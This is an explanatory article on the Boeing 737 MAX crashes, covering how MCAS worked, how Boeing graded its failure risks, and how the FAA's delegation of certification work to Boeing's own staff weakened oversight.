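# Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS and the Breakdown of Delegated Certification

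## Relying on a certified aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet, the fourth generation of a family first approved in 1967. Two MAX jets crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people aboard died, 189 on the Lion Air flight and 157 on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry into the Lion Air crash, found no information about MCAS in either the flight manual or the crew's training.

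The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design, including MCAS, in March 2017. Airlines bought the aircraft, pilots flew it and passengers boarded it largely because of that approval, since almost none of them could have examined the software themselves. The MAX case raises the question of how far an official approval can substitute for one's own evidence.

### How a 737 raises and lowers its nose

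When a pilot pulls back on the control column, the upright lever in front of each seat, the elevators tilt and the nose comes up. The elevators are two hinged surfaces on the rear edge of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On the 737, the whole stabilizer also pivots.

Pilots use the column for manoeuvres and the stabilizer for steady flight. Without trim, the pilot of a slightly nose-heavy aircraft would have to hold the column back for hours. To trim the aircraft, the pilot adjusts the stabilizer until the aircraft keeps its attitude with no pressure on the column. The stabilizer can move through about 17 degrees, and an indicator between the pilots shows its position in units, with low numbers meaning nose-down.

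One electric motor drives the stabilizer in response to trim switches on each pilot's control wheel and to automatic systems such as the autopilot and MCAS. A pilot's switch overrides an automatic command for as long as the pilot holds it. Two trim wheels, one on each side of the console, turn whenever the stabilizer moves, and a pilot can turn them by hand. The two cutout switches are behind the thrust levers. Moving either one to CUTOUT removes power from the motor, which stops MCAS but also disables the pilots' electric trim, leaving them with the trim wheels.

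The stabilizer can overpower the elevators. In its review of the accidents, the FAA (2020) concluded that repeated MCAS commands could move the stabilizer so far that a crew could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone. The 737's control system normally guards against this by blocking nose-down trim while a pilot is pulling back, but KNKT notes that adding MCAS required changing that safeguard.

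MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the airflow breaks away from the wing and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. A small vane on each side of the 737's nose swings to line up with the airflow, and a sensor measures how far it has turned. The reading feeds the stick shaker, which rattles the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall, and is also used to calculate the airspeed and altitude on the pilots' displays. MCAS, as Boeing first delivered it, used the reading from one side only, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One bad sensor could therefore make MCAS trim the nose down while also shaking the captain's column and making the captain's airspeed and altitude readings wrong.

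### What a crew can check

Pilots can check many things themselves. They read the maintenance log, set the stabilizer for the aircraft's centre of gravity and compare the captain's instruments with the first officer's. When the first officer called out 80 knots on Lion Air 610's take-off run, the captain's display showed 79 and the first officer's 81, so that comparison showed no problem. The flight recorder was already recording a difference of about 21 degrees between the left and right angle-of-attack sensors, but the pilots had no display of either sensor's reading. Boeing sold that display as an option, which about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen but Lion Air had not.

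The left sensor was a replacement, fitted the day before. The old sensor had an intermittent electrical fault of a kind the aircraft's computers can detect, so warning flags had appeared in place of the captain's speed and altitude. The replacement was worse in one respect, because its circuits worked but its readings were wrong, and the computers passed them on as good. The FAA calls such data "valid erroneous".

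Pilots rely on maintenance work that they cannot check themselves, as the sensor's history shows. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, overhauled the sensor and approved it for service in November 2017. An engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, installed it on 28 October 2018. The recommended installation test needs a special fixture, which Denpasar did not have. The engineer used the maintenance manual's alternative, moving the vane to its top, middle and bottom positions and reading the result from a computer, but kept no record of the readings. KNKT could not establish that the engineer had carried out the test properly. A proper test would have exposed the error. The captain who flew the aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning could not repeat any of this work. He relied on the engineers who had released the aircraft for flight, and they had relied on the repair shop's approval of the sensor.

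A mechanic with the right fixture could have caught the sensor fault, but pilots were in a weaker position with MCAS. Even its visible symptoms were ambiguous, because the Speed Trim System, an older 737 function, also turns the trim wheels in manual flight, so a moving wheel does not prove there is a fault. Pilots depended on Boeing's manuals and their airline's training to know what the software did and when. Both pilots and airlines depended on the FAA to ensure that the software met the rules. House investigators concluded in *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. If they were right, neither the airlines nor the FAA could have supplied the information pilots lacked.

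### Reliance, trust and institutional warrant

To rely on a system is to act on the expectation that it will work, whatever one feels about its maker. From 2007 to 2016, the European Union barred Lion Air from flying to its member states. An Indonesian passenger who knew this but flew with the airline anyway, because it was a fast and cheap way to travel between islands, relied on Lion Air without thinking well of it.

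What that passenger lacked was trust, the belief that a person or organisation is competent and will deal honestly with those who depend on it. Lion Air seems to have had it in Boeing. In November 2011 the airline signed an order that included 201 MAX aircraft. Boeing applied for certification of the design only on 30 June 2012, a date given in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. At the time of the order there was no finished aircraft to test and no approval to point to, so the airline had to go by its opinion of Boeing. (A contract can do some of the same work, so an order is imperfect evidence of trust.)

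Calibrated reliance means adjusting how much one relies on a system to match how dependable it is in the situation at hand. About half a minute after Lion Air 610 left the ground, the captain's altimeter read 340 feet and the first officer's read 570. The first officer stopped taking either figure for granted and asked the controller what altitude the radar showed. Checking was sensible, but the controller's answer of 900 feet was weaker evidence than it might seem, because a controller's screen gets its altitude from the aircraft's own transponder.

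Pilots can rely on a warning too much or too little. The captain's stick shaker ran for most of that flight because of the false sensor reading. A crew that believed it would have lowered the nose for no reason, but a crew that learned to ignore stick shakers would be in danger at the next real stall. Pilots also cannot calibrate their reliance on a piece of software without knowing that it is on board. The pilots who flew the same aircraft the evening before stopped the nose-down trim with the cutout switches, but they were judging the trim system as a whole by the behavior they observed.

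Passengers can hardly calibrate their trust in an aircraft, and pilots can do so only within limits. Beyond that, they depend on institutional warrant, a justification for relying on a system that comes from an institution having checked it rather than from the user's own evidence. The Lion Air aircraft had a certificate of airworthiness dated 15 August 2018, valid for a year and with no limitations. That certificate gave anyone who boarded on 29 October a reason to expect a safe flight, even if they didn't know what a stabilizer is. How good a reason it was depends on what the institutions behind the certificate had examined, not on how much confidence passengers had in them.

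### Two approvals

An aircraft needs two separate approvals before it carries passengers, and news reports tend to call both of them certification.

A type certificate covers a design, meaning the drawings and specifications from which a manufacturer builds every aircraft of the type. The textbook *Airworthiness* explains that when an authority issues one, it states that the applicant has shown the design to meet all applicable requirements. The certificate does not permit anyone to fly. In the United States, the FAA issues type certificates and can amend one to cover a new version of an approved design. It did this for the MAX on 8 March 2017, when it granted Boeing an amended type certificate for the 737-8, the first of the MAX models.

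An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft and permits it to fly. In the United States, only FAA inspectors and authorised designees, who are outsiders empowered to act for the agency, may issue one, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*. A US certificate remains valid as long as the aircraft matches its approved design, is in a condition for safe operation and is maintained according to the regulations, according to the FAA's *Standard Airworthiness Certificates*. An aircraft on another country's register gets its certificate from that country, so Indonesia was responsible for Lion Air's. The US National Academies also list a production certificate, which confirms that a manufacturer can build aircraft to the approved design, but it matters little to the two crashes.

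On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could resume issuing airworthiness certificates on the agency's behalf for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. On 3 August, the FAA (2026) announced that it had itself issued an amended type certificate for the MAX-7, the smallest MAX model.

The miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in 2018 was a defect of that one aircraft, but MCAS's dependence on a single sensor was part of the design, so every MAX that Boeing built correctly had it. The Ethiopian aircraft that crashed in much the same way in 2019 had no known technical troubles before its last flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. An airworthiness check compares an aircraft with its approved design, so even a very careful check would not have caught the dependence on one sensor. Only the design approval could have caught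 it, and a design approval attests compliance with the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that compliance does not necessarily ensure safety.

### Why "self-certification" is a loose description

The Associated Press report on the July decision, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026), uses the common term "self-certifying". The term is loose but understandable for the final check on finished aircraft, because Boeing employees do issue the airworthiness certificates. However, they issue them as representatives of the FAA, which can take the power back, as it did for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

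The FAA issued the 737 MAX's type certificate, but that decision rested on many smaller ones, each made in two steps. First, the manufacturer shows compliance by running tests and analyses and using them to argue that the design meets a given requirement. For example, the manufacturer and its suppliers carry out safety assessments, which the FAA then reviews and accepts, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Second, someone with the regulator's authority finds compliance, which means judging that the manufacturer's showing is good enough.

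The term "self-certification" is partly accurate for this second step. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises Boeing employees to make findings on its behalf, and they made many of the findings for the MAX. One Boeing employee could prepare the case that the design met a requirement, and another could accept it for the government. The FAA describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group within the company, but Boeing still pays its members.

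The FAA approved the 737 MAX and answers for that approval, but much of the checking took place inside Boeing. It is therefore misleading to say either that Boeing certified itself or simply that the FAA certified the aircraft. After the crashes, the FAA acted as if it mattered who did the checking. When Boeing submitted its redesign of MCAS, the agency kept every compliance finding for its own staff, and it put the work at more than 60,000 hours.

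## How certification work passed to Boeing's own staff

Delegated certification is older than the FAA. The FAA's chronology of the practice begins in 1927, when the government appointed fifty doctors to examine pilots on its behalf. In 1940 it appointed the first designated engineering representatives, private engineers who could judge for the government whether a design met the rules. Some were independent consultants, but others were paid employees of the manufacturers whose designs they judged.

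Delegation to whole companies began in 1956, when the aircraft industry was growing faster than the government's staff. At first it covered makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the FAA, gave its head a general power to delegate certification work. The FAA later extended delegation to companies that modify aircraft (1965) and companies that design major repairs (1978). It gave much the same reasons at each expansion: designees would work faster than its own staff, the government would save money, and FAA engineers could turn to other safety work.

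At a 1973 hearing, Congressman Jack Brooks said that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the NTSB testified that the safety problems the board had seen were isolated and generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation rather than from the idea itself.

### From appointing engineers to authorising a company

By 2005 the FAA was running several programmes for companies that did certification work on its behalf. The rule *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced them with a single programme, the ODA. Companies completed the move in November 2009, and Boeing's ODA dates from that year.

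In an ODA, the company is the holder, and the employees who make findings are its unit members. Under the older system for individuals, the FAA chose each engineer, dealt with that engineer directly and could decline to renew the appointment. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises the company, which selects the unit members and assesses their work. By rule, unit members are not FAA appointees, and the agency does not renew their appointments.

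In comments on the draft rule, Boeing, Piper Aircraft and an industry association objected to any FAA review of individual unit members, arguing that the new system was meant to supervise organisations. The FAA replied that it would review a company's choices until the company had shown it could choose well, and that it expected experienced companies might one day select people without review. Fourteen of the 36 commenters opposed the rule in general, including United Airlines and two unions that represent FAA staff. The agency insisted that the ODA did not introduce "any type of self-certification".

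Under the FAA's new "systems approach", its staff would check whether a company had the people, procedures and facilities to make sound findings, and would spend less time on each person who made them. One commenter warned that this would mean less technical oversight and, in time, less safety. The FAA predicted the opposite, reasoning that its engineers would have more time for critical matters.

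The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) found that the FAA no longer oversaw each company employee who did certification work, since that was now the company's job, but had not yet built the system-level check meant to make up for it. Of 159 engineers and inspectors on six oversight teams, 70 had not completed the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 company staff and had reviewed the work of nine; the auditors' statistician thought almost 60 would have been an adequate sample. About half of the 123 findings from two years of audits concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors. These figures describe the programme in general, not Boeing's unit in particular.

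Before the ODA, individual designees had been in regular contact with an FAA engineer. In Boeing's ODA, managers and advisers stood between unit members and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that unit members were supposed to try to resolve difficulties inside the company first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact only on technical questions about a documented method of showing compliance, and the unit member then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation.

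A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the old designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites this remark as a sign of what the ODA had removed. But the committee's report also shows that the FAA seldom dismissed designees and was slow when it did. In one case, the appointment ended more than three years after the agency first had concerns. The threat of dismissal may still have kept engineers honest, but supervision under the old system was not especially close.

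The FAA has kept to the choice it made in 2005. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses, quotes the latest procedures, in which the agency still prefers organisations to individual designees because organisations are more efficient to manage.

### Two laws that pushed the same way

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required the agency to work with industry on problems in its certification process, including the complaint that FAA offices interpreted the same rule differently. That April, the FAA set up a joint committee, chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who advised on the company's ODA. In May the committee turned the Act's request for a better process into a call for more delegation, recommending that the FAA expand the ODA programme and use it fully.

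The FAA included the recommendations in a reorganisation of its certification service, which took effect in July 2017, four months after it had approved the MAX. Unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors had objected to the plan in February 2017. According to their report, the plan proposed cutting engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. The unions doubted that later audits would catch problems an engineer could have caught before approval. They also had an interest in protecting jobs, but the Inspector General's findings on the audits gave their safety argument some support.

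The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 was more direct, telling the agency to delegate fully the functions listed in a company's approved procedures manual unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. It also ordered the FAA to create an ODA Office to make delegation decisions more consistent, which opened in March 2019. The Act became law in October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash, so it played no part in the approval of the MAX. But it shows that just before the accidents, Congress thought the FAA was delegating too little.

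### From application to certificate

A manufacturer begins certification by applying to the FAA. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing sent its first proposal for the MAX in January 2012. On 30 June, which other investigators treat as the application date, Boeing submitted a paper comparing the new aircraft with the previous generation, the 737 NG. The paper listed 201 significant changes, including 94 to aircraft systems, of which 13 were to the flight controls. It mentioned MCAS briefly, as one of several software changes.

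The applicant and the FAA then settle the certification basis, which lists the rules the design must meet and the version of each that applies. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes the basis as the outcome of a negotiation.

The certification plans come next. Each covers one part of the aircraft and sets out how the manufacturer will show that the part complies, by analysis, ground test or flight test. The FAA decides whether to retain each item of work, so that its own engineers judge the result, or delegate it to the ODA. In principle, it delegates familiar, low-risk matters and retains whatever is new or critical to safety.

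The division of certification tasks between the FAA and a manufacturer can change during a project. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, and system safety documents that covered MCAS were among the items it added. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted certification plans instead, and put the share delegated at the outset at about 40 per cent. It also noted that the FAA had let Boeing's ODA accept many of the plans, a practice that did not seem common with other companies, though the team had not studied those closely. An ODA that accepts a plan judges whether the company's proposed tests are the right ones, as well as whether the company passed them.

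Unit members then reviewed the results of Boeing's tests and analyses. Their findings of compliance counted as the FAA's on delegated items, but on retained items they could only recommend approval to the FAA, which made the decision. Once the findings were complete, the FAA was supposed to review the work according to risk and issue the amended type certificate.

One FAA office dealt with Boeing throughout. The Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, near Seattle, had two jobs: its engineers made the findings that the FAA had retained, and they also audited Boeing's ODA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported these staffing levels in 2019:

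| | Staff |
|---|---|
| Boeing's ODA | about 1,500 |
| FAA's Boeing office | 45 |
| Engineers within the FAA's Boeing office | 24 |

Six of the 24 engineers were senior. The office covered five Boeing aircraft families, with two technical staff assigned to each. Some of the technical staff were new and had little airworthiness experience.

The comparison of 1,500 with 45 does not by itself show that the FAA had too few people. Its staff did not have to repeat the work of the 1,500, and a small office can supervise a large one if it chooses well what to check. The review team wrote only that 24 engineers "may not be sufficient". A better reason for concern is that the FAA had no way of knowing whether it had enough staff. In 2015 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the agency had left its Boeing office, then about 40 people, out of the model it used to estimate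 staffing needs.

A shortage of engineers also affects what the FAA delegates, because the agency can make a finding itself only if it has someone competent to do so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA have enough staff that a lack of experienced engineers would not constrain decisions about delegation, which implies that the team thought such a lack could constrain them.

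### The Changed Product Rule

The FAA keeps tightening its design standards. A wholly new aircraft has to meet the latest ones, but a derivative, meaning a new version of an approved design, does not always have to. The Changed Product Rule determines which standards apply to a derivative.

The FAA first asks whether the changes to an aircraft are so substantial that it needs a new type certificate. Its guidance on this question covers large structural changes but not changes in software or in what the crew must do. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative. The agency then asks whether the changes are significant, and in July 2012 it decided that the MAX's were. As a result, every part that Boeing changed, or that a change affected, had to meet the standards in force on the date of application. The other parts only had to meet the standards, some from 1967, under which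 the FAA had previously approved them.

A manufacturer can also ask for an exception to a newer standard by arguing that it would not add materially to safety or that meeting it would be impractical. Boeing did this for the rule on crew alerts. On most airliners designed since 1982, a central system displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 has no such system, and in a June 2012 presentation Boeing acknowledged that the plane's alerts would not meet the current rule. Boeing warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and more training for pilots. It therefore planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA accepted the argument.

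The decision on crew alerts may have been reasonable taken alone, but nobody had to consider the exceptions together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer incorporate the safety advances in newer rules. Regulators can therefore approve one amendment after another to a 1967 design, each with a defensible list of exceptions.

The rule also splits up the examination by requiring reassessment only of a change and the areas it affects. MCAS was a change, and it relied on readings from the angle-of-attack sensors. But Boeing had carried those sensors over from the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not require anyone to reassess them. The review team proposed also examining areas "affecting a change".

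Boeing reinforced the effect in its submissions by treating each change separately and showing that it complied with each relevant regulation. Most of the failure analyses also stopped at the subsystem level. The review team thought the rule was instead meant to make engineers assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until they show otherwise. But it concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule and its guidance as written. The guidance did not define words such as "affect" and "material", and FAA officials disagreed about how to apply it.

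Whether a new type certificate would have produced a safer aircraft is disputed. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, who all said that it would not, and that the FAA would have examined the aircraft no more closely. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have had to meet rules that the MAX avoided. The FAA might well have examined a new design no more closely, but it would have applied a stricter standard for crew alerts. Some experts think better alerts could have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

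Under this rule, an approval dated 2017 does not mean that the whole aircraft meets the standards of 2017, or even of 2012. The certificate's public data sheet is supposed to show which version of each rule applies, but it is unreliable. It lists the rule on equipment that pilots use in the cockpit as though it covered the entire MAX, although Boeing and the FAA had applied it only in part.

### The case for delegation, and the conflict of interest

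The FAA could not do all of the certification work itself. Congressional auditors estimated in 1993 that this work had grown fivefold in half a century. In 2015 the agency had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers. Expertise was also a problem, because the people who know most about a new flight-control computer tend to be those building it. A regulator that refused their help would have to hire them away or judge their work knowing less than they did.

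The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that most of the world's aviation authorities also delegate. It concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. The team severely criticized the FAA's handling of the MAX, which makes its acceptance of delegation more credible, although many of its members worked for agencies that depend on delegation.

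The system's safety record, which its defenders also cite, is weak evidence for the ODA in particular. US airlines had one passenger death in the decade or so before the review, but airline safety also depends on crews, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and many of the aircraft then flying were approved before the ODA existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that the two new Boeing models developed under the ODA, the 787 and the MAX, were both later grounded. Two aircraft are too few to prove that the ODA made aircraft less safe, and the committee accepts that the ODA was not to blame for every fault in them.

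Critics reply that unit members answer to both the FAA and Boeing. The law treats designees as separate from their employer when they perform delegated functions, but Boeing still pays unit members, supervises them and decides on their careers. Before it approved the MAX, the FAA had found in enforcement investigations that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had instead represented the company. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, it required the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA not to advocate for Boeing. Later inquiries also found signs of pressure on lower-ranking unit members.

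The presentation on crew alerts listed Boeing's own authorised representatives among the people whose "buy-in" the MAX programme needed for its exception. This could mean that the representatives were a real obstacle whom the programme had to persuade, or that managers saw them as colleagues whose support they wanted before the company faced the regulator. An outsider reading the document could not have told which was right.

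The conflict of interest predated the ODA, since manufacturers had also paid many of the older designees. The ODA weakened the safeguards against it, because the company now chose the people who did this work and stood between them and the FAA. Moving every finding into the agency would not remove outside influence. The same House investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. But government engineers do not depend on the applicant for their pay, which is a good reason to have them make the most important findings.

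Regulators who delegate certification work must know which findings to review themselves. Some foreign authorities publish guidelines that require a manufacturer to bring them any item that is critical, novel or similar to one that has caused trouble before. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish how anyone chose which items to bring to the FAA's Boeing office. The FAA could delegate safely only if it recognised unusual features, and it depended largely on Boeing for its knowledge of the MAX's features.

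## The design and safety assessment of MCAS, 2011–2016

Boeing first added MCAS to the MAX to correct how the control column felt in a steep, fast turn. By the time the FAA approved the aircraft, one activation could move the stabilizer more than four times as far as it could when Boeing first assessed the danger of a false activation.

### New engines on a low aircraft

By 2011 Airbus was selling the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with engines that burned less fuel. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response, so it decided to put more efficient engines on the 737 NG.

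The new engines, CFM's LEAP-1B, had larger fans, and the 737 had little room for them. The plane sits low because it was designed when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The NG's engines cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with at least 28 on Boeing's 787 and 29 on its 757. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines farther forward and higher.

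This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack. Air flowing around an engine's casing at a steep angle produces some lift, and because the casings sat ahead of the centre of gravity, that lift raised the nose. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020), an outsiders' analysis based on public information, cites this explanation. The House committee instead attributed the effect to engine thrust. The NTSB reports that Boeing's own tests and analysis traced it to the engine and its casing, which fits the lift explanation rather better.

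The problem appeared in a test called a wind-up turn, in which a pilot keeps tightening a high-speed turn. The pull on the column should grow steadily heavier as the turn tightens. On the MAX it grew lighter, so a pilot might pull farther than intended and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, which certification rules are meant to prevent. Boeing also had a commercial reason to fix the problem. According to KNKT, pilots would have needed simulator training if the MAX had pitched very differently from the NG.

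Boeing tried small vanes on the wings and other aerodynamic changes, but they were not enough. It then turned to software, as it had on a military tanker version of its 767, and built MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System. MCAS lowered the nose with the stabilizer so that the pilot had to pull harder to hold the turn. Pilots use the stabilizer to reduce the force they need to apply to the column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered using it to add force a new use that the regulations had never accounted for.

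In a limited simulator session, the same team found nothing unsafe about high-speed wind-up turns with MCAS switched off. Boeing therefore seems to have needed MCAS at high speed to satisfy a handling rule rather than to prevent an imminent loss of control. Adding it made sense only if a false activation would be very mild or very rare.

### From fast turns to slow flight

Flight tests also showed that the MAX behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed with the flaps up when it had only the older Speed Trim System to help. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to deal with this.

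The original MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. The revised version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers (speeds as a fraction of the speed of sound), falling to 0.65 degrees at high ones. The larger figure was justified because slower air pushes less hard on the tail, so the stabilizer must move farther to have the same effect. Even so, 2.5 degrees is about 15 per cent of the stabilizer's range.

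The extension also meant that MCAS could operate in ordinary flight. Airline pilots have little reason to fly a wind-up turn, but every flight spends some time at fairly low speed with the flaps up soon after take-off.

Sources disagree about the purpose of MCAS. Bergstra and Burgess judged it very plausible that Boeing did not intend MCAS to prevent stalls, mainly because the company had repeatedly said so, though they acknowledged that other writers disagreed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which saw Boeing's data, was less sure. An aircraft that stalls should drop its nose in a way the pilot cannot miss. The review team thought the drop in Boeing's flaps-up stall tests probably came from MCAS moving the stabilizer, not from the aircraft's natural behaviour. It could not rule out that MCAS and two related functions together amounted to a stall protection system. If they did, the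 design conflicted with FAA guidance, which does not accept a stall protection system that a single failure can set off.

### The logic of MCAS

MCAS ran in the 737's two flight control computers. On any given flight, one of them was in charge of the Speed Trim System, which included MCAS. The left computer was in charge on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated. Each computer got its angle-of-attack reading from the sensor on its own side.

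As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked like this:

1. Check whether the autopilot is off, the flaps are fully up, and the angle of attack from the one sensor is above a threshold that depends on the Mach number.
2. If all three are true, move the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, up to the limit for that Mach number.
3. If the angle of attack falls below the threshold, move the stabilizer back to where it started.
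4. If a pilot uses the electric trim switches at any point, stop and let the pilot's command through.
5. When the pilot stops trimming, wait five seconds and return to step 1.

With a working sensor, this loop ends by itself because the nose comes down, the angle of attack falls, and MCAS reverses its stabilizer movement. If the sensor is stuck at a high reading, lowering the nose does not change the reading, so MCAS does not reverse the movement.

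A pilot who did not use the trim switches would face only one activation, because MCAS stopped at its limit and only pilot trim reset it. Pulling back on the column neither stopped nor reset it. But a trained pilot would use the trim switches to relieve a heavy column, and five seconds later MCAS would start moving the stabilizer again.

The limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Suppose that MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot trims back 2 degrees. The next activation then starts half a degree out of trim. After five such rounds, the stabilizer is still 2.5 degrees out of trim after the pilot's correction, and the next activation takes it to 5. KNKT identified three ways to prevent this buildup: no longer using electric trim, trimming all the way back each time, or turning the motor off with the cutout switches. A pilot who knew how MCAS worked could have chosen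 among them, but the manuals did not describe its logic.

Boeing's requirements for MCAS, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, specified that the system must not interfere with recovery from a dive. The MCAS logic did not enforce this requirement when the sensor reading was wrong.

### Grading a false activation

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways in which a function can fail and grade each by how bad the result would be. The grade determines how rare the failure has to be. Certification work uses four classes:

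| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (one in 1,000) |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or a heavier workload | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with a crew that may not cope reliably | 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

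Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which airliners usually fly. It rated the same failure as "hazardous" in the operational envelope, a wider range that includes manoeuvres such as the wind-up turn.

Engineers generally have to carry out two detailed studies only for failures graded hazardous or catastrophic. A failure modes and effects analysis works out what happens if each part breaks, and a fault tree analysis works back from an accident to every combination of faults that could cause it. KNKT found that, because of the major grade, Boeing drew no fault tree for an unintended activation of MCAS. KNKT thought that a failure modes analysis would have identified the dependence on one sensor. The grade also meant that Boeing did not have to give MCAS a reading from a second sensor, although the aircraft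 had two.

Using both sensors is not as simple as it sounds. Bergstra and Burgess point out that a designer must first decide which error to prevent. Suppose that each sensor independently has a small probability p of falsely reading high, and a small probability q of missing an angle that really is high:

| MCAS activates when | False activation | Missed activation |
|---|---|---|
| The one sensor in use reads high | p | q |
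| Either sensor reads high | about 2p | q² |
| Both sensors read high | p² | about 2q |

An anti-stall system might use the either-sensor rule, because a missed activation could be fatal. For a system that only adjusts the feel of the column, the both-sensors rule is better. Boeing's own grades favoured the second choice: it rated the loss of MCAS as minor and a false activation as major or worse. It used neither, and MCAS simply inherited the single channel of the Speed Trim System. (Two sensors are never fully independent, since the same icing or the same maintenance mistake can affect both, so p² is optimistic.)

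### How a hazardous failure came to need only 10⁻⁴

The hazardous grade should have been the demanding one, since it carries a target of 10⁻⁷. Boeing met the target by multiplying two probabilities. A false activation would be hazardous only if it happened while the aircraft was in the operational envelope, and Boeing put the chance of being there at 10⁻³. The sum is then:

probability of a false activation × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷

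so the probability of a false activation need only be 10⁻⁴ or less. The system could fail once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times as often as the unadjusted target would allow.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected to using the 10⁻³ figure to calculate how reliable a system must be. The figure appears in an FAA guide to flight testing, and the team believed it was meant to help choose which handling tests to fly. The team wrote that using it in reliability calculations was not the industry's standard approach.

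The step also meant that the hazardous grade no longer added any requirement. MCAS still had to meet the 10⁻⁵ target for a major failure in normal flight, and any system that meets that target also meets the hazardous grade's target of 10⁻⁴.

Whether a single sensor was reliable enough depends on which target applied. KNKT made a rough estimate from the MAX fleet at the time of the Lion Air crash. About 250 aircraft with two sensors each, flying 2,000 hours per aircraft, gave a total of a million sensor hours, during which one sensor failed. That rate, 10⁻⁶ per hour, is ten times lower than the target for a major failure but ten times higher than the target for a hazardous one. One failure is very little to base a rate on. Boeing told KNKT of 25 stick shaker activations, most of them due to angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on all 737s over 17 years. That is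 about one in 10 million hours, close to the hazardous target.

On the longer record, Boeing's estimate of how often sensors fail was not far off, but it made a larger mistake about what would happen when one did. If a false activation could destroy the aircraft, the target was 10⁻⁹, and the failure rate in the same record is about 100 times higher. The fail-safe principle in FAA guidance also requires a design to survive any single failure, however rare.

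### Four assumptions about pilots

A false activation could count as major only if pilots would deal with it quickly. Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed the following:

- Pilots will readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Doing so will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to reduce a heavy load on the column, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
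- Pilots will follow the emergency procedures that they have learned by heart.

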